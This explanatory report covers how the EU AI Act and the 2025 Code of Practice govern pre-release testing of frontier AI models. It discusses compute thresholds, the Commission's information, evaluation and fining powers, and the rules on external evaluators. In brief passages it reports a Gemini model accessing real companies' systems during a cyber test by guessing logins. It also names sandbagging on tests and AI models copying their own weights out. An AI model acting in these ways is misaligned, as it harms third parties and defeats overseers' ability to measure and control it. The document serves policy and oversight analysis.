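# Assessing frontier AI models before release in the EU: the AI Office, external evaluators and the industry's objections

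## What is assessed, by whom, and when

Pre-release assessment is the examination of a powerful AI model before the public can use it. Who may examine the model, and how deeply, depends partly on law and partly on private agreement. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since 1 August 2024. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks they find, but it does not generally require an EU authority to approve a model before release.

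According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, a company that sells an AI system for a use the AI Act ranks as high-risk, such as border control, will have to complete a conformity assessment and affix a CE mark before the sale, as its published answers to questions about the Act explain. Frontier models, an everyday term for the most capable models at a given time, do not have to meet these requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to keep a model off the market in an urgent case if it makes a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. The release goes ahead unless the Commission decides to do this.

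### Which models the rules cover

The Act treats a model separately from the products that contain it. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products, such as chatbots. The legal definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer could try to extend that exception to a model in its last weeks of testing.

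Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computing its training took. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

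Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, including model evaluation. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can have a significant effect across the EU, for example on public health or security. A model falls into this class when its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". That threshold rises as models improve. It is also hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb, unless the provider can show otherwise.

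A provider can often estimate the figure on the back of an envelope. For some large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns in training, or weights) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words that make up the training text). The formula multiplies by 6 because, for each token, each parameter uses about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it.

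Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is 3.6 times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which would not be enough to put this model below the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold if the company has counted everything. The total includes fine-tuning after the main training run and the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the company discards.

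The provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. With 16,000 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the larger model would take about 53 days to train. Providers have to plan that much computing in advance, which is why the Act can ask for early notice. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, and it may well know this before training starts.

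In its notification, a provider may argue that the model is less capable than the computing power used to train it suggests. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk and a model that needs them still carries that risk. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. For example, a company that trains a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) need not count the compute used to train the large one, so a small but strong model can fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. In such cases, the Commission can use other criteria to designate a model as having systemic risk.

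### What counts as a release

The relevant legal event is "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU in the course of business, for money or free of charge. Providing access over the internet is enough, even if the company doesn't hand over a copy. Internal use can also count, at least where the model is essential to a service the company sells in the EU or where it affects people's rights there.

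The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large training run as one model, so a product launched under a new name may legally be an existing model with further training. An assessment required only when a model is first placed on the market would miss such a launch. The Commission therefore applies the duty to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life, from the start of the large training run, with more thorough work before key decisions. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

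### Who does what

The provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and only the Commission can enforce their providers' duties. The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. External evaluators are organisations independent of the provider that test its model, usually by agreement with the provider. Most of the leading evaluators are outside the EU, according to the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps European organisations prepare for AI-assisted attacks and use AI in their own defence.

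### What an evaluation is, and why access matters

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Suppose a tester builds a small practice network with one known security flaw and runs a test fifty times in which the model is told to break in. If the model gets in on thirty runs, its success rate is 60% on that task, with the tools and instructions it was given.

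A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may have been trained not to use it. To find out which, the tester can disguise the request or ask the developer for a version without the safety training. The two tests can give different results, and a report that gives only the refusal rate is little help in judging what a determined attacker could achieve.

The tests themselves carry risks. In September 2026 Google said that one of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it took to be part of the exercise.

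How much an evaluator can learn depends on access. An API, an interface for sending inputs to a model and receiving outputs, is enough for the break-in test above, but the evaluator sees only what the company's servers send back and may not know what filters sit in between. An evaluator who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it to remove the refusals and inspect its internal calculations. Source code shows how the company built and runs the model and its filters. Internal documents can show which tests the company ran, which it dropped and what its staff worried about. An outsider can't learn these things by questioning the model. The Commission can ask for all of these kinds of access through requests for information and under separate access rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings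 Implementing Act* page.

Even with more access, providers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Stopping after fifty runs, as in the example, is one such choice, and a model that fails all fifty may still succeed on the two-hundredth attempt.

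### Three routes to an assessment before release

Providers do most of the assessment themselves. The Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, and the preamble, quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, calls for this "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The same passage mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so it does not require an outside evaluator every time. The 2025 Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they meet their duties, goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to complete a full risk assessment before release and to send the AI Office a Model Report justifying the decision to release. The Code also provides for external evaluators. A provider that does not sign still has the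 same legal duties and must show another adequate way of meeting them.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may do so to check compliance when the provider's documents leave the matter open, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The AI Office is not obliged to evaluate any particular model, before or after release, and the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the office's "first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose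 firm represents providers.

The remaining route is a voluntary agreement, in which a company lets a government body or another outsider test its model without a legal demand. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have favoured the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, because it has no regulatory power. The Commission has been slower to get access. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities, while talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model were at an earlier stage (Sharecast News, 2026). The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering access. That was fair in May, but since August the Commission has been able to demand access.

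ENISA depended on an invitation to test Mythos 5, so it had little say over the timing. By the time it got to test the model, selected partners had been using it for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

Further measures exist only as plans. In its Action Plan of July 2026, the Commission promised criteria for external evaluators and support for a European evaluation capacity in 2027. The plan has no legal force, as the cybersecurity news site The Record notes. The Commission added that this capacity would not be a conformity assessment body, so the new testers would not issue licences. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

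### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. | European Commission |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission issues its guidelines on general-purpose models. | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose models begin to apply, without enforcement powers for the first year. | Future of Life Institute |
| 11 May 2026 | The Commission confirms talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access to their models. | Sharecast News |
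| 7 July 2026 | The Commission presents its Action Plan on cybersecurity and AI. | European Commission |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission adopts detailed rules on access to models. | European Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin to apply. | European Commission |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information. | Mätzler |
| 10 September 2026 | News reports say that ENISA has access to Mythos 5. | Euronews |
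| End of December 2026 | The Commission's target date for guidance on European access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. | European Commission |

### What developers object to

Developers object that each week of external testing can delay a launch while competitors go ahead. They also object on confidentiality grounds, because weights, source code and internal documents are among their most valuable secrets, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Bertuzzi reports that technology companies also dispute that the Act applies to a model before its market launch.

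## The AI Act: the Commission's powers before and after release

The objection that the Act does not apply before a market launch is stronger against some of the Commission's powers than others. This section therefore describes the articles first, roughly in the order a provider meets them. The provider notifies the Commission of its model and evaluates the model. The Commission can then ask for documents, test the model itself, request changes and impose fines.

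A company can notify the Commission of a model, receive a request for documents the next day and still launch the day after, unless the Commission separately decides to stop the launch.

### Classification and notification

A model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways under *Article 51*. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and which evaluators can also measure with benchmarks and other technical tools. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Those criteria include training compute, benchmark results and the number of registered users. Nobody can count registered users before release, so the Commission will usually find it easier to designate a model that is already on the market.

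The provider has to act first by notifying the Commission that its model will cross the compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it has two weeks from when "it becomes known" that this will happen. For example, a company that decides on 1 March to train a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to launch it in November has until 15 March to notify, although the model does not exist yet. The notification must show that the model meets the condition, so it will contain compute estimates, but it can hardly contain test results at that stage.

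If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can still designate it after learning of it in some other way. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and only with new, detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again, by which time it may well have replaced the model. The waiting period does not apply to a provider that contests the compute presumption in its first notification.

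According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the scientific panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert has to give the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may include information the panel has gathered on its own initiative. The Commission is then allowed, but not required, to use its powers after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the Board), which brings together representatives of the member states.

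It is uncertain how many models this procedure will cover. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the heavier duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. If it does neither, the AI Office will spend part of its time on models that few people worry about.

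The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though Article 52 sets no date for the first edition. Without a list, outsiders have to guess which models qualify from published compute estimates or company disclosures. In 2025, the safety chapter's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, but the examples have no legal effect. Even a current list might leave out unreleased models, because the duty to publish is subject to the protection of trade secrets, and the name of a model still in training could be one.

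### What the provider must do itself

Article 55 (full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page) sets out the provider's duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to get round the model's safeguards or make it do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

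The article sets no pass mark or minimum number of tests, and it does not require the provider to send its results to the AI Office before launch. A provider could run weak tests, find nothing alarming and release the model, and the AI Office might not learn how weak the tests were until it asked. The phrase "state of the art" constrains providers somewhat, because a test that was adequate in 2024 may no longer be good enough. But the provider still makes the first judgment about what is good enough.

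### Requests for information

The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes the request for information, the mildest of the Commission's formal powers. The Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to draw up, including its evaluation records, without giving any grounds for suspicion. It can also ask for further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf if the panel can justify needing the information for its own work.

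The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The article does not set the length of the deadline. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they say. Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

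A request can also begin with a complaint from a customer. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model can report a suspected breach by the model's provider. Because such a company works with the model every day, it may notice failures that the AI Office would miss. But it also depends on the provider for access, so it may be slow to complain.

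Article 78 limits what the Commission can ask for. According to the text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* page, authorities "shall request only data that is strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data against cyberattack and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. Article 55 applies these confidentiality rules to everything the Commission obtains under it, including trade secrets.

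A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objects that the Act never defines "strictly necessary" and that the standard sets too high a bar for regulators. The objection has some force, because a provider can use an undefined term to dispute every item in a request. But under the text, necessity depends on the power the authority is using, which helps the Commission. If the AI Office is investigating whether a model can help criminals break into hospitals, it can easily explain why it needs the code of the filters meant to prevent this. It would have more trouble explaining why it needs the company's entire training code to check one benchmark score. A provider that thinks a request goes too far can refuse it, but it risks a fine that it would have to fight in court.

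The duty to delete data only partly addresses developers' worries about leaks. It shortens the period in which someone could steal the data from the Commission, but it does not reduce the risk during an evaluation, when the most people have access.

### Evaluations by the Commission

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting the Board.

- **Compliance.** The AI Office may test any general-purpose model to find out whether its provider is meeting its obligations, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Commission therefore has to ask for documents before it asks for the model.
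- **Systemic risk.** The AI Office may test a model with systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Those two words mean that it can also act without an alert. It does not have to send a request for information first, and it does not have to suspect the provider of breaking any rule.

The second ground is more useful before or soon after a launch, when time is short. A provider may comply fully with the Act and still have a model that worries the panel.

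The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, who must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel. Those criteria include independence from AI providers, which could rule out an evaluator with close financial ties to one of them. The request for access must state the reasons for it, the deadline and the fine for refusing. The practical arrangements are in implementing rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1755.

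Before it requests access, the AI Office may open another structured dialogue, this time about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. A provider has good reason to take part, because convincing test results might persuade the office that it doesn't need to run its own tests. The office can also find out what the provider has already tried, so that its own experts don't repeat it. The danger is that a provider can prolong the talks while it sells the model.

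The Commission can use poor evaluation results as grounds for corrective measures or as evidence of a breach. A provider whose model does well gets no certificate or other formal approval, and the AI Office can examine the model again later.

### Corrective measures

The European Commission may request measures from a provider where this is "necessary and appropriate", according to its *Article 93* page. It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 or to reduce a risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine.

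The Commission can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act does not attach this condition to withdrawal, which is odd, because withdrawal is much harsher. The general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate would probably limit its use in practice. The Commission would struggle to justify taking a model off the market if a better filter would solve the problem.

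Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate a model for systemic risk, is missing from this list. Articles 53 and 54 cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright policy and the appointment of a representative in the EU. Read literally, then, Article 93 does not let the Commission tell a provider to carry out an evaluation it has skipped. The Commission would have to evaluate the model itself, restrict its sale or fine the provider. This may well be a drafting slip, but it remains in the consolidated text of July 2026.

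During a structured dialogue, the provider can also propose commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A company might promise, for example, to limit a model's hacking abilities to users who have passed an identity check. The Commission gets a result within weeks and the provider avoids a finding against it, but the public may learn little about how dangerous the model was.

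### Procedural rights and fines

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that EU law already grants to manufacturers and importers of ordinary products. These rights, set out in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, apply to model providers with the necessary changes, according to the recital reproduced on the legislation site Springlex (2024). Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how it can appeal. The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting, except in urgent cases, when it can hear the company afterwards.

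The ordinary procedure's ten working days are too long if the AI Office first learns of a serious problem a week before launch. The Commission will then have to rely on urgency, and Regulation 2026/1755 has its own interim measures for such cases.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the relevant rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. When setting the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

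The maximum depends on T, the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

Take a provider that refuses to let the AI Office test its model and had a turnover of €20 billion last year:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is therefore €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the limit is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Elsewhere in the Act, the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount applies to small companies, but Article 101 has no such exception.

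For a large provider, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days' sales. For a fast-growing company it equals fewer, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. A provider whose turnover has risen from €2 billion to €20 billion in a year faces a maximum of €60 million, which it now earns in little more than a day. Losing the EU market is a greater threat to such a company than the fine.

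The definition of turnover can matter even more. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", but the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* reads the Act's fines as depending on the turnover of the whole group. For an AI laboratory with an annual turnover of €400 million in a group with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum fine would be €15 million if only the laboratory's turnover counted and €9 billion on Freshfields' reading.

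A provider can challenge any of these decisions. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page, the Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act. Its jurisdiction over fines is unlimited, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to make the Act easier to apply. The package is now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* page. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change Articles 51, 52, 55, 78, 88 to 94 or 101. Its amendments to Articles 95, 96, 97 and 99 concern other matters, such as guidelines and the penalties for AI systems. The Omnibus also does not change the exclusion for research before market launch, on which the industry bases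 much of its argument.

The Omnibus affects model providers indirectly. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act, and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office must receive adequate resources, though only within the normal budget procedure. The Omnibus does not specify a number of staff, although the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

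The bigger change concerns AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Where one company makes both the model and the product, as with most well-known chatbots, the AI Office now supervises the product too, with some exceptions. When supervising these products, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and it can impose penalty payments for each day that a company refuses to cooperate. Articles 91 and 92 give it none of these powers over the model itself.

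The two sets of powers may overlap in practice. The AI Office can use what it learns from an inspection only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the AI Act as a whole. On a literal reading, documents that officials find while inspecting a chatbot could therefore serve as evidence about the model underneath. The office would still need a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot, and a court might not let it use inspections to avoid the limits of Article 91. The premises must also be in the EU, which excludes the American headquarters where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research.

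### Does the Act reach a model before release?

Recital 114 supports the view that a provider's duties start before release, because it calls for evaluation especially before a model first reaches the market. Article 55 also supports this view, because it covers systemic risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its release and use. A provider that began work at launch could do little about risks from development. The cybersecurity duty would also come months too late if it began at launch, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as training has produced them.

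The early notification requirement is stronger evidence that the Act covers models before release, because it is in a binding article and would make little sense if the Act covered only released models. The European Commission expects providers to notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models".

The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further and count a model's life, for legal purposes, from the start of the large training run. Signatories to the Code of Practice similarly accept that a model's life includes development before it reaches the market. They must finalise their safety framework, a written plan for managing systemic risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. The company that notified on 15 March would have until 12 April, long before its launch in November. But neither document can settle the dispute,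 because the guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation and the Code is voluntary.

The industry can point to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before their release from the Act, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* page supports this reading, because the recital attaches providers' obligations to models "once" they are on the market. These are good arguments, and Recital 114 can help a court interpret Article 2(8) but cannot override it.

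The two sides can be reconciled, because an obligation that begins at launch can still require work beforehand. A provider that releases a frontier model without first evaluating it breaches Article 55 at the moment of release. The Commission can then ask for the records of earlier tests and fine the provider if there are none. Recital 97 also supports this reading, since it provides that the research exclusion does not affect the duty to comply when a model later reaches the market.

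The case is harder if the AI Office asks for documents or access two weeks before launch and the provider refuses. Articles 91 and 92 apply to the provider of a general-purpose model. The company can reply that a model in testing is not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, and that the company is not yet its provider. The Commission can answer that Article 52 already treats the company as a provider, since it had to notify the model. On the text alone, the company probably has the better argument, because Article 52 creates one specific duty before release, which does not mean that the Commission's other powers all start then too.

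However, the argument works only in fairly narrow circumstances. Recital 97 excludes models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping. A company that gives early access to a few chosen customers in the EU is already supplying the model there, even if it calls this a preview. The Commission also treats all versions from one large training run as the same model, so it considers a new version of a released model to be already released.

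Refusing would also gain the company little. The AI Office can repeat its request the day after launch, when the objection no longer applies, and a provider that has just refused can expect a thorough examination. The public bears most of the risk from the delay. If the model is dangerous, people will already be using it when the test begins, and if the company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies.

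### Models used only inside a company

A company may never release a model to customers but use it internally for months to write software or help develop the next model. Recital 97 generally exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) concludes that the exemption does not cover these models.

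The most natural reading is that "always" cancels the exemption for internal use but not the exclusion for research. The word comes straight after the exemption, while the exclusion comes later and has no exception for systemic risk. "Always" could also be read as bringing in every powerful model from the first day of training, but the order of the sentences makes this unlikely.

The answer depends on whether the company is using the model or still developing it. The two are hard to separate in an AI company, because the engineers who use a new coding model every day also find its faults. The words "sole purpose" help the Commission, because research is no longer the model's only purpose if the engineers' work with it goes into products that the company sells.

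Geography is a bigger obstacle to applying the Act to internal models. An internal model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service covers a company's own use "in the Union". The Commission therefore has a reasonable case that the Act applies if engineers in Dublin use a company's internal coding assistant, but a weak one if only engineers in San Francisco use it, even if the model is the most capable in the world and a theft of its weights would endanger Europeans.

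The Commission would also have to know that the model exists. A company that never intends to release a model in the EU may conclude that it does not have to notify the Commission. The AI Office cannot inspect the company's offices in California, and it can hardly request information about a model it does not know about. It would have to rely on a tip, an alert from the scientific panel or the company's own announcements.

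## The Code of Practice: what a developer must do before release

Article 55 does not specify who tests a model for systemic risk, how long the testers get or which results should stop a launch. The Code of Practice settles some of this for the companies that sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, most of which involve work before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page has the full text.

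Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which took about a year and drew more than 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the Board have since confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A company that signs the Code promises to follow the chapter, but its legal duty is still the one in Article 55.

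### The framework

A signatory starts by writing its Safety and Security Framework. This plan must specify when during development the company will run quick tests, for example each time the training compute doubles. These tests can be automatic and don't have to meet the standards of the full assessment before release. They are useful because a company that discovers a dangerous skill halfway through training has more options, such as changing the training data, than one that discovers it a week before launch.

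The plan also sets tiers of model capability for each of the main risks and describes the safeguards each tier needs. At least one tier must be higher than any the company's model has reached, so the company has to plan for a more dangerous model than the one it is about to release. It must estimate when it will build such a model, though it can give a range of dates. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders can influence its decision to go ahead, and it may answer that they can't.

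The company "confirms" the framework once it has the approvals its own procedures require. It then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to it. The AI Office can raise objections, but the company does not need its agreement.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, if the model makes them much easier to cause or much more harmful.
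- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks that the model makes possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, where someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take important decisions.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. It could conclude that there are none, but it must tell the AI Office how it searched.

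At least one company considered manipulation the most disputed item on the list. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned filing in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to remove it because a model's power to manipulate depends heavily on the product around it. The drafters kept it in the final text. The objection has some merit, since a chatbot that remembers a user's worries for months can exert more influence than the same model answering a single question. But testers can measure how far a conversation with the model shifts people's opinions, and signatories are expected under the chapter to consider foreseeable products when they assess a model.

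For each risk, the company then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a small criminal group using the model to find flaws in hospital software. The tests it runs later have to imitate these scenarios.

### Testing and estimating

Evaluations before release must be at least state of the art, and some testing must be open-ended so that testers can find behaviour they weren't looking for. The company has to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in its scenarios could. If the criminals in the hospital scenario could retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, the testers have to try that too. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs worse than it can because it detects a test.

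The company also has to test its safeguards by attacking them, and the more its decision to release the model relies on a safeguard, the more thorough that test must be. A company that plans to release a model with strong hacking skills behind a filter therefore has to spend much of its effort trying to break the filter.

The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. It might estimate a 1–2% chance per year of a cyberattack causing €1–5 billion of damage, which gives an expected loss of €10–100 million a year. It may instead just call the risk "moderate". The AI Office can question each figure in the first estimate, but it will have trouble comparing one company's "moderate" with another's.

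### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A signatory may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable by its own written criteria, with a safety margin for what it may have missed. The size of that margin can determine whether it may proceed.

Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 50% of a set of difficult break-in tasks, and its new model succeeds in 44%. If the company uses a safety margin of ten percentage points, it treats the score as 54% and adds the safeguards, but with a margin of five points the score counts as 49% and the company releases the model without them. The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate" and names some uncertainties it must cover, such as tests that understate the model's abilities and improvements after the assessment. It doesn't specify the size of the margin, and the company also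 chose the tasks and the 50% threshold.

If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it has to hold the model back or restrict access until it has fixed the problem. It adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, though it can reuse earlier work that is still valid. The same rule covers further development and use of the model, so a company might have to interrupt a training run to comply.

The safeguards can include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or opening the model to vetted users first. The company must also protect the weights from theft by attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, and by insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone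 can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### The Model Report

The company writes up all of this in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. It must describe how the company made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. It must also include every evaluation result that helps explain the risks, with the methods and scoring.

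For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of what testers put into the model and what came out. With these, an official can check whether the model really lacked a skill or merely refused, or whether the test software crashed. But five is a small number. If a model succeeds in 10% of runs, the chance that five random samples contain no success at all is:

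0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So the AI Office would have a 59% chance of seeing only failures. The company must add any run that matters for understanding the risk. The AI Office can also ask for more random samples, but it will know to ask only if it reads the scores as well as the samples.

The report must reach the AI Office by the time the company releases the model. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the report up to 15 business days later, but it must provide an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead with the release and describe any material changes in the risk landscape, such as a new training method that makes powerful models cheaper to build.

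**The AI Office does not have to approve anything before release.** The chapter contains no approval step for the framework, the tests or the report. The AI Office's judgment of good faith affects when the full report is due, but it cannot stop the launch. A company that sends its report on launch day has kept its commitment, even though the AI Office has had no time to read it. If officials find a serious gap after the launch, they have to rely on the Commission's powers under the Act.

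The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### When outsiders must test the model

Appendix 3.5 goes further than the Act. With two exceptions, a signatory must have adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test the model before release, in addition to its own staff. The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so a company may need outsiders to test for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

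#### Models similar to safe ones

A company doesn't need external evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on up-to-date benchmarks for general ability and for the specific risk, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also have no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous.

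If the reference model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, a cheaper model that scores 58% could qualify for the exception, but a new flagship that scores 75% could not. The exception therefore mostly helps companies that release smaller or faster versions of models they have already assessed.

The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. A model that qualifies only by its release date may never have had an external test. This gap will close as models improve, because a frontier model of late 2026 will score far above anything from mid-2025, so its developer can't use one of those older models as a reference.

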